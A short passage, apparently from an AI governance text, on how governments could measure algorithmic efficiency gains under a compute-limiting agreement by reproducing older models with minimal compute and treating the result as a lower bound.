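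The project would be dangerous because it would create the methods, and perhaps the model, that the agreement exists to prevent, and someone might steal them. A safer version would try to reproduce older, harmless models with as little compute as possible. If the team needed a tenth as much compute as a year earlier, governments could use this direct measurement of g at the next review. The test would miss methods that work only in larger runs, and a violator might have better researchers, so governments should treat the result as a minimum estimate of the progress a hidden project could have made.
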